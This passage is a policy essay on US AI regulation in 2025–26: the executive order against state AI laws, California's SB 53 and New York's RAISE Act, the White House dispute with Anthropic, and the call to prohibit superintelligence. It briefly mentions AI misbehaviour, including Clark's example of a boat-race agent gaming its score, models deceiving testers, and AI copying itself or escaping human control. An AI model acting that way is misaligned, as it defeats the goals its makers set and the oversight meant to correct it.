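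- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state ones. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrode state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
- Sacks and Kratsios would draft a bill for Congress to preempt the rest.

The exemptions apply only to the draft bill, which Trump said must leave alone lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI. They do not limit the task force or the list of onerous laws. For child safety laws, protection from a federal lawsuit rests on Sacks's remark at the signing that "we're not pushing back on that". Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, noted that the exemptions were missing from a version that circulated in November, so the Republican critics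 had won a concession.

In the order, Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and that to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He did not name China. He complained that fifty different state regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; that some laws, such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, may force models to give false answers; and that some states regulate beyond their borders. All three complaints may be true even if state laws do not slow the training of frontier models. Vance gave a more partisan reason, that preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025).

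Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force in January 2026. The legal arguments against the state laws vary in strength. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. That makes it harder to attack an AI law merely because it affects companies elsewhere. It is also hard to argue that federal regulations already override the state laws, because the administration had avoided writing such regulations. A free speech challenge is more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content, and a developer could try the same argument against mandatory safety reports.

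### What the laws ask of developers

At the signing, Sacks said that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and had passed over 100. Like OpenAI's count of 781, that total includes bills on deepfakes, chatbots, hiring software and other subjects. At the time, only California had a law written specifically for the catastrophic risks of frontier models. New York followed later in December, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

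| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same companies |
| Safety plans | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an immediate danger to life | Report within 72 hours |
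| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Neither law lets the state stop a training run or approve a release. New York's original bill forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that rule. The remaining rules mostly require paperwork about tests that the leading companies already ran.

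In a Bloomberg TV interview reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025), Sacks based his argument about cost on the burden to "small companies and startups". He was right that a fixed cost hurts a small company most. If each state's rules cost a developer $2 million a year, rules in all fifty states would cost $100 million. That is a fifth of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 1 per cent for one with $10 billion. If only two states had rules, even the smaller company would pay less than 1 per cent.

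Start-ups, though, are mostly outside the frontier laws. Training a model with 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100 chips, which perform about 10^15 a second, would take about 28 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $55 million even if the chips ran at full speed throughout, and real training runs are much less efficient. Laws like Colorado's, which cover systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, are more likely to burden a start-up. They could seriously harm a small company selling hiring software, but they do not apply to training a frontier model. The administration was using the burden of laws like Colorado's to argue against the frontier laws.

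A better version of the patchwork argument is about delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz he could hardly imagine how his company would comply with "50 different sets of regulation". If many states required their own tests before release, with conflicting definitions and timetables, the combined delays could matter in a race measured in months. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute raised a simpler concern in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. He worried that companies that want to sell everywhere follow the strictest state's rules, so lawmakers in California and New York end up making policy for people who never voted for them.

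Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, has a point about who should write the rules, but the same point also explains why the present laws delay developers so little. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, or 24 when lives are in danger, meets both states' deadlines. In *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, O'Donoghue (2025) accepted the complaint about inconsistency but opposed the ban because it would halt the experiments that lead to better policy. The usual remedy for fifty different state rules is one federal rule, but for most of 2025 the administration and its allies were asking Congress to remove the state rules before creating a federal one.

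### State laws and federal bills in 2026

States kept pursuing AI legislation after the order. In spring 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which adds outside audits of whether a company follows its own safety plan. Republican resistance to preemption also continued. Byron Donalds, the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida, said he disagreed with Trump on the issue, according to Transformer's 5 June newsletter, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

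The day before, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use them. In exchange, it would impose federal transparency rules like those of California and New York and require frontier developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISI. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough and whether the company followed them. Transformer called the draft the most serious AI safety bill so far, but many safety groups opposed it because of the preemption. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and some senior Republicans thought the preemption was too narrow.

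The draft separates two claims that the administration had combined, that audits help China and that state audits duplicate federal ones. A federal audit would take as much of a developer's time as an identical audit in Illinois, so anyone who thinks audits help China should oppose both, while anyone who objects only to duplication should accept the federal one. Sacks, by then out of office, still made both complaints that June, when he told Fox Business that he wanted a unified federal framework and that an overreaction to AI could "hand this incredible technology to China", as Moriarty reported.

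In mid-September, ten months after Trump had demanded a national standard, Vance was still saying that Congress and the White House should agree on regulation. The argument about China had been enough to get an order from the White House, where Sacks, its chief advocate, helped write the policy and nobody had to defend the loss of a particular state law. Senators and governors did have to defend such losses. Blackburn had to consider Nashville's musicians, and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after using a chatbot, had written to Congress opposing the ban. Most Republican opponents agreed that America had to beat China, but they asked what that had to do with a state law on deepfakes or child safety, and the ban's supporters had no good answer.

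## White House advisers against "doomers" and Anthropic

In 2025 Sacks and Krishnan seldom explained how a particular safety rule would help China and more often criticised the people who asked for such rules, whom Sacks usually called "doomers". He said that their predictions had failed and that a few rich donors were paying for their campaign. In October he accused Anthropic of frightening the public to shape regulation for its own benefit.

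### From June to September 2025

Many of the advisers' complaints concerned effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Some effective altruists think preventing a catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping human control, matters more than most present needs. Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances, has been the largest funder of work on that danger.

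Sacks once shared some of this worry. In 2024, before he joined the government, he wrote that AI was a wonderful tool but AGI was "a potential successor species", and that OpenAI's mission to build AGI unsettled him. By mid-2025 he was describing people who raised alarms about AI as part of a plot. After Barack Obama shared a newspaper article about AI and job losses and called for public discussion, Sacks told Republicans that this was "part of an influence operation". He said effective altruist billionaires had organised it to bring about "Global AI Governance".

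At about the same time, Sacks and his co-hosts agreed on the *All-In* podcast that AI could threaten human existence, but said the United States also had to beat China. One speaker put the chance of China winning the race at 30 per cent and thought an AI catastrophe was less likely. This comparison does not account for how bad each outcome would be.

In June, Sacks wrote on X that DeepSeek had caught the doomers off guard, because they had claimed that the United States was years ahead and that China would slow down if America did. If the doomers had got their way, he wrote, the United States "would have already lost the AI race". He added that many of them were now trying to "rebrand" as China hawks.

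R1 weakened the claim about the lead, but it did not show how China would respond to an American slowdown, because America had not slowed down. Nor is it clear that the best-known proposal for a pause would have made America lose the race. If the laboratories had followed the 2023 letter and stopped for the minimum of six months, they would have started again in September 2023, sixteen months before R1 came out. Sacks had a stronger case against a few campaigners who had wanted much stricter limits, which would have stopped companies from releasing models that people now use every day. But he attributed their views to a much larger group.

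On 9 August, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote in a post that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the full post. Sacks wrote that the doomers had expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves the others far behind and becomes a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, their developers kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths.

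He called this situation "Goldilocks". Five large American companies were competing hard, which he said would help America win the race and stop any one of them from controlling the technology. He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of companies and government that used "Trust & Safety" as a pretext for censorship. He also thought predictions of mass job losses were as "overhyped as AGI itself", though he added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

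The fact that companies keep overtaking one another shows that none has taken off yet, but one still could. The "doomers" Sacks was answering had mostly not predicted a take-off by August 2025. In Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*, it comes two years later. Competition among five similar companies also does not reduce the danger that somebody will use a model to make a biological weapon. It may increase the danger, because a company that stops to fix a problem loses customers to the other four.

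Krishnan went further and said events had proved the idea of imminent AGI wrong. He also defined the race in a way that did not depend on AGI. On 16 September he told a Politico conference that market share would decide who won, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). The next day he said the aim was for most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). A safety test reduces market share only if it delays a product for long or puts buyers off, and some buyers might prefer a model that outsiders had tested.

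### The October dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had been at odds with the White House for months. It had lobbied against the ten-year ban on state AI laws and hired several officials who had worked on AI for Biden. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* noted that Amodei was absent from Trump's dinner for technology executives in early September. The company had also reportedly refused to let federal law enforcement use its models for domestic surveillance. Also in September, it became the only major AI company to support California's SB 53.

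On 13 October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley in his newsletter, *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He compared the public to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He complained that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public otherwise.

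Clark gave three main reasons for his fear. First, developers grow AI systems without fully understanding them, and tests of Anthropic's newest model, Sonnet 4.5, had found many more signs that it was aware of its situation. Second, AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend. In 2016, when Clark and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they had written about an AI that was supposed to finish a boat race in a video game. It learned to go round in circles instead, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points. Third, AI was starting to write useful parts of the code for its successors.

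He did not ask for a pause or mention any state law. He wanted AI companies to listen to the public, and the public to make companies publish data on jobs, children's safety and misbehaving systems. But a suspicious reader could point to one passage, where he said that a "public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that a crisis would surely come.

Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

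The claim about responsibility is the easiest to check, and it is wrong. States introduced hundreds of AI bills that year. In *AI #138 Part 2*, Mowshowitz could recall only one that Anthropic had ever endorsed outright, SB 53. In 2024 the company asked California to weaken SB 1047, an earlier bill on catastrophic harm, and even then gave it only mild support.

Clark told Bloomberg the attack was "perplexing", because Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* summarised his other replies. Clark said he preferred a federal standard and had backed the California law only because Congress was slow. He compared transparency rules to labels on food and medicine, and said modest rules now would reduce the chance of a harsh reaction later, like the one he thought the nuclear industry had suffered.

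Krishnan joined in that week with a longer post, saying that an "AI safety industrial complex" with ties to the left was angry about losing influence (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". He also asked how many of their employees thought the chance of catastrophe was below 10 per cent, and why organisations such as Open Philanthropy paid for most forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive.

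Krishnan then connected this complaint to foreign rivals. He imagined someone in 1997 studying whether Google's search method could help people make biological weapons, and declaring it a threat to mankind. Such people, he wrote, could have stopped a lot of technology and "ceded it to our adversaries". The example is a useful warning about false alarms, but hardly anyone raised that alarm about search engines, while many people who build AI have raised it about AI. By 2025 most of those raising it were asking for published safety plans, which would not have stopped Google.

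Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, was irritated by Sacks's post but agreed with Krishnan that parts of the safety movement had relied too heavily on very short timelines and consulted too narrow a range of experts. He also acknowledged that the movement had lobbied and had influenced the Biden administration. Krishnan had urged safety groups to consult Arvind Narayanan, a sceptic. Mowshowitz pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given Narayanan $863,143 to develop a test of AI's ability to do AI research.

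Other campaigners saw the attacks as intimidation. The TechCrunch article *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* quoted Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who thought Sacks was worried because the safety movement was growing and people wanted to hold companies accountable.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a prominent Democratic donor, then called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said his venture capital firm had invested in it. Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Musk, whose xAI was missing from Hoffman's list of responsible laboratories, endorsed the reply. Hoffman said Sacks clearly had not read his post. Nolan reported that Sacks also denied targeting Anthropic. Sacks noted that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use, and said the company had chosen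 to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration".

Amodei responded on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said he strongly agreed with Vance's recent remark that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and that the country should try to maximize the good and minimize the bad. Citing Vance was clever because it suggested that the vice president disagreed with his ally Sacks. But the remark was so general that it committed Vance to nothing, and Sacks could have accepted it too.

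In the rest of the statement, Amodei listed a $200 million defence agreement, Claude's use on classified networks and the company's praise for the AI Action Plan. He said Anthropic had opposed only one provision of Trump's budget bill, the ban on state AI laws, and had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers. In December he went to Washington to repair relations. Jones (2025) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that he met officials and senators and spoke of the importance of America and its allies "winning the AI race".

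### The billion-dollar campaign

In November Sacks again criticised the donors, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used $1 billion to turn Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He took the figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few people, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had been convicted of fraud.

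Critics of the movement were right to raise Weiss-Blatt's finding that a few donors pay for much of this work. Sacks called her total "propaganda money", but it covers years of efforts to study the danger as well as reduce it, including technical research. The AI industry also had money for persuasion. In August 2025 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, where Krishnan had been a partner, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose AI rules they considered too strict. By April 2026 safety groups were also recruiting online content creators to spread their warnings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

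As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a survey in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The same survey found 40 per cent in Canada and 36 per cent in the Netherlands, and an American publicity campaign is unlikely to explain Dutch opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the dangers the donors talk about.

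### Three different accusations

In October Sacks combined three accusations in two sentences: that the fears are false, that the people expressing them are insincere, and that the rules would favour established companies. Each could be true without the others, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| Accusation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The fears are false | Progress stalls, or more capable models remain easy to predict and correct | Models deceive their testers, or AI greatly speeds up AI research |
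| The fears are insincere | People say something else in private, or warn only when it pays | They gave the same warnings before they had a product to sell, or gave up money because of the danger |
| The rules favour incumbents | Small companies bear most of the burden, and large ones lobby for the rules | The rules spare small companies, and large ones lobby against them |

The evidence in October 2025 was mixed on whether the fears were false. Clark could point to strange behaviour in tests and to AI writing code for its successors, while Sacks could point to a year of steady progress without a take-off. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, gave Sacks's side some support, noting that AI could do impressive scientific work but still needed supervision because it failed at simple tasks. Laboratories have since given AI a much larger part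 in their research, which makes Clark's concern harder to dismiss.

The accusation of insincerity is weaker. Clark and Amodei wrote about the boat in December 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed, when OpenAI was a non-profit with no product to sell. Anthropic has also given up revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies, although a reputation for principle has commercial value. Albergotti, a technology journalist, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

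He also quoted Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator who agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere but called the company hypocritical. Shapira argued that a company that warns of disaster while building the technology makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. Anthropic's usual defence is that others will build powerful AI anyway, so careful developers should be at the front. The China objection is the same argument applied to countries, so Anthropic is badly placed to reject it outright.

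### Is it regulatory capture?

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago who later won a Nobel prize, gave the theory of capture its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually seeks its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists had often assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The government can give the industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices.

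The industry gets its way because its gains are concentrated and the public's losses are spread thinly. Suppose a licensing rule is worth $100 million a year to each of five companies and costs 100 million customers $10 each. The customers lose $1 billion and the companies gain only $500 million, but each company will spend heavily to get the rule, while hardly any customer will bother to oppose it. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

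The best argument for Sacks's charge starts with compliance costs, which large companies can bear more easily. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers. The market for these suppliers also became 17 per cent more concentrated, because websites tended to drop the smaller ones. Google gained ground on its rivals but had not designed the law to produce that result, so a rule can favour incumbents without regulatory capture.

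Anthropic also had more say than most companies do in the rules that govern it. It had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies, and it already did most of what the law requires, so complying cost it little. If a rival had to spend more, Anthropic would gain a small advantage even though the law applied to both.

The advantage is too small to explain Anthropic's actions well. Suppose the law costs a company $10 million a year, which is probably high for publishing plans and reporting incidents. That would be 0.14 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $7 billion a year, and 2 per cent of revenue for a company that had just passed the law's $500 million threshold. The law's duties do not apply to most of the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending.

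The behaviour of Anthropic's competitors is also hard to explain if SB 53 favoured large developers. OpenAI and Google had asked Washington in March to override state rules, and OpenAI did not say it could "live with" SB 53 until after it had passed. Other California bills also met strong opposition. Two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, each reported spending nearly $200,000 lobbying the state's legislature in the first half of 2025 on bills that included two on child safety. In Stigler's theory an industry obtains regulation, but here one company supported it while most of the industry wanted less.

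Stigler's theory covers any use of government power for an industry's benefit, including the power to cancel rules. Federal preemption would have given AI developers a concentrated gain and spread the risks across the public, and several of the largest developers had asked for it. Sacks also had investments in AI, and the White House had given him ethics waivers that let him keep some of them while working on AI policy. The law professor Kathleen Clark, who is not involved in the dispute with Anthropic, called these "sham ethics waivers" (Michigan Public, 2025). The waivers were based on an official judgement that his remaining interests were too small to affect his work.

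The charge of regulatory capture would be much stronger against a licensing scheme. A licence controls who may enter a market, as the aviation board did, and the companies with the most staff and lawyers would find it easiest to get one. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a related complaint in November 2025, that companies like Anthropic were using dubious studies to win rules that would shut out open models, The Decoder reported. In August 2026 Sacks still accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answered that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

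A danger may be real even when a company profits from a rule against it. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals known as CFCs, began to support international limits on them, and it stood to make money from the replacements. Scientists had established by studying the atmosphere that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and DuPont's financial interest had no bearing on that evidence. A profit motive is a good reason to check a warning with people who have nothing to gain from it. Government testers could do that for AI, as Anthropic had proposed in March.

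### Distrust and the China objection

The accusation of regulatory capture makes people who ask for restraint look untrustworthy, which strengthens the argument that restraint is dangerous because it helps China. The companies that build frontier models know the most about how much a safety rule would slow them down, but if one of them says a rule would barely do so, the accusation gives officials a reason to ignore that company.

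Sacks's claim that doomers had rebranded as China hawks was especially useful against Anthropic, which took a harder line on China than the administration did. It let him treat the doomers' support for chip controls as another pretense. Amodei wrote in October that the real risk to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips", not a state law that applied only to the largest companies. Sacks called himself a "China hawk" that month while defending the administration against people who wanted a tougher policy, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). Some of his friends also invoked China to defend him. When the New York Times investigated his investments, one billionaire wrote that while Americans bickered, "our rivals are studying David's every move".

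The advisers' attack on the doomers undermines their own warning about China. Vance's fear that America might never regain a lost lead depends on the kind of take-off that Sacks said was not happening. Sacks wrote in August that companies keep overtaking one another. If that continues, a country that falls a few months behind can catch up, and in the meantime it loses mostly sales. Sacks could reply that a take-off is unlikely but so serious that America must not risk being second. That is reasonable, but many doomers make the same kind of argument for safety rules.

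Amodei had wanted democracies to win the AI race since at least the Paris summit, so the attacks did not change his position on China. Anthropic was not asking for a pause in 2025, but the attacks probably made one harder for it to propose. In October it had to defend a law about publishing safety plans against the suspicion that the law would help China, so it had little to gain by suggesting that anyone stop training.

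## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, eight days after Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to ban building superintelligence, which went far beyond anything Anthropic had asked for. The institute had organised the 2023 pause letter, but this time it also recruited some well-known Trump supporters, whom the White House could not easily dismiss as left-wing doomers.

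### The statement and its signers

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once most scientists have reached a consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public has given its "strong" buy-in. In a short preamble, the organisers welcomed new AI tools but warned that many leading companies hoped to build, within a decade, AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". They listed dangers ranging from lost livelihoods and liberties to human extinction.

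The call did not specify how many scientists make a consensus, how anyone would measure buy-in, or who would decide that both conditions had been met. It defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Chase Hardin said "most" cognitive tasks. A model could meet Hardin's definition well before it met the call's, so a regulator would have to choose between them.

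Signers disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023. Both descriptions are partly right. The 2023 letter asked for an immediate pause of at least six months. The 2025 statement would have let laboratories keep training ordinary models but required them to stop when they came close to superintelligence, with no date for resuming.

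The prohibition would not disadvantage the United States until somebody could build superintelligence, which weakens the China objection. But the ban's lack of a time limit strengthens the objection, because a country that stops alone indefinitely will lose any lead unless its rivals also stop. The signers named no country, but a ban that did not bind China would do little to prevent the disaster they feared.

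Supporters had circulated the text privately. One of them, commenting on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, believed that the organisers had secured major names before approaching everyone else. The signatories held widely differing political views. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported that the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had signed alongside the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had also signed.

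Two signers had a connection to Vance's remarks. Beck was the radio host interviewing Vance when he warned that America might never regain a lost lead. Paolo Benanti is an AI adviser to the Pope, and Vance had told Douthat that he hoped the Church would provide moral leadership on AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also highlighted Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest supporters.

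The statement gained more than 15,000 signatures on its first day and passed 50,000 soon afterwards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. By July 2026 it had 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. Without those 5,000, the total is still about twice the number the institute counts for the 2023 letter. Signing takes little effort, so the total better indicates how many people the campaign reached than how strongly they cared.

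No head of a major American AI developer signed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that he had written to all of them but expected no signatures, because they felt "irresistible pressure" not to let a competitor overtake them. He hoped to stigmatise the race until the government stepped in. By contrast, in May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

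That comparison exaggerates the change, because endorsing a priority commits a company to much less than endorsing a prohibition. But some of the leaders had said things in public that were close to the 2025 text. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* noted that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all said they would slow down if they could, or wished they had more time. All three could reply that they meant a slowdown by everyone, which the statement offered no way to arrange.

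### Replies from Krishnan and Ball

Neither O'Brien nor Transformer reported an official White House response to the statement, and none seems to have followed. The closest thing to a response came from Krishnan, who was still in office. On social media, he endorsed criticism by Dean Ball, who had left the administration in August, and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz, who had signed the statement, described the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

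Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and mainly questioned how a government would carry it out. He thought any real policy "would not feel nice to sign", because only some form of global coordination could stop everyone from building superintelligence, and a body strong enough to do that would itself be dangerous. He also worried about the first condition, because scientists learn whether a system is safe partly by building and testing it. He did not see how existing research could continue if they had to agree on safety beforehand.

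Some people who replied defended the lack of detail. The writer Scott Alexander argued that a statement of intent lets people find out how many others agree, and that they can work out plans afterwards. Tegmark said campaigners had been right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour was much easier to regulate, which is true, since an inspector can see a child in a factory but cannot easily see what a data centre is computing.

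Others disputed Ball's account of enforcement. One critic pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without creating an all-powerful authority. Medicines are an example, although a national ban works for them because a bad drug mostly harms people in the country that allows it. Superintelligence built in one country could harm everyone, so Ball was right that enforcement would have to cross borders. But an international enforcer need not have unchecked power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has safeguards agreements with more than 180 states and cannot govern any of them.

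Mowshowitz found a tension in Krishnan's position. Krishnan had said that AGI was not coming soon, and if so, banning something even more capable would barely affect development for years. Calling the ban "Stop AI" makes sense only if superintelligence is near or if officials would set the threshold low enough to cover ordinary models. The second is realistic, because regulators cannot easily measure how close a model is to superintelligence and might use training compute instead, as Biden had done.

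Most of the discussion of China came from the signers. Tristan Harris, who campaigns about the harms of technology, wrote that neither the United States nor China "wins" by building something it cannot control. As evidence that agreement was possible, he said Xi Jinping had personally asked to add a promise about AI and nuclear weapons to his last meeting with Biden, in November 2024. There, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This shows that Beijing will discuss the subject, but neither government had to give anything up or let the other verify its compliance.

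### Sam Altman's two hearings

OpenAI's testimony to Congress roughly shows how far the debate had moved by 2025. On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would set up a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and take licences away from developers that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests of whether models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves out of their maker's control.

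Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman appeared before Cruz's Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Cruz asked how much a heavy-handed system of prior approval, like the one he attributed to Europe, would harm America in the race. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also told the senators that the United States was ahead, but not by much time.

Cruz's question invited that answer. Altman might have rejected the word "heavy-handed" while still supporting a narrow licence for the largest models, but he did not propose one. In 2023 his own first recommendation had been licensing, made to a Democratic-led subcommittee that was looking for ways to oversee AI. By 2025 Republicans controlled the Senate, and the committee wanted to speed up AI development.

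Altman's position had begun to change before Trump returned to office. Eight days after the 2023 hearing, he said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. In July 2024 he wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian governments. The next month OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and argued that rules on frontier models should come from Washington.

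The argument that a pause would help China was also older than the administration. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired it, said that "the world won't wait" and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. He wanted safeguards but not a "flat stop sign". Senators at the time welcomed licensing but already rejected a pause. By 2025, Altman's testimony no longer supported licensing, the middle option, but neither he nor the committee had ever supported a pause.

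### Changes among safety groups

Sacks claimed in June 2025 that many doomers were trying to rebrand as China hawks. Safety campaigners did start talking more about national security, but it is hard to find a group that demanded a pause in 2023 and had renounced that demand by 2025.

The Center for AI Safety is the best example of the change in emphasis. In March 2025 its director, Dan Hendrycks, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Mowshowitz reviewed it in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one country tried to build superintelligence alone, its rivals, fearing domination, would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later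 by striking data centres. Each country would hold back because it expected this response.

The three also wanted tighter control of AI chips and more chip-making in America. They used security language because, in their view, a superintelligence in one country's hands would threaten every other country, whether or not it escaped human control. A China hawk could accept that argument for restraint. It rejects the administration's idea that one country can safely win the race, and it relies on the threat of sabotage instead of the trust that a negotiated pause would need. Deterrence may be no more stable than such a pause, however, because a government would have to recognise a dangerous project in time and guess correctly what would provoke an attack.

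Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who later signed the October statement, made a similar argument to the House committee on competition with China. In his written testimony, Beall (2025) said the country was in two races: a familiar contest for commercial, military and political advantage, and a race to superintelligence, which he called unprecedented and harder to understand. This distinction let him support competition with China while warning against the race to superintelligence as its most dangerous part.

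The Future of Life Institute also changed its language. In 2023 it had asked laboratories to pause. In the October 2025 press release, Hardin wrote that the signers were calling for "secure innovation through controllable AI tools" rather than slowing AI development. The institute was asking for a longer stop than before but stressed that it did not want an immediate slowdown, which is some evidence that the word "pause" had become a liability.

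Mowshowitz blamed the 2023 letter for part of this. He had not signed it but was glad when it appeared, and now thought he had been wrong to welcome it. He wrote that opponents had used it for years to attack anyone who worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause.

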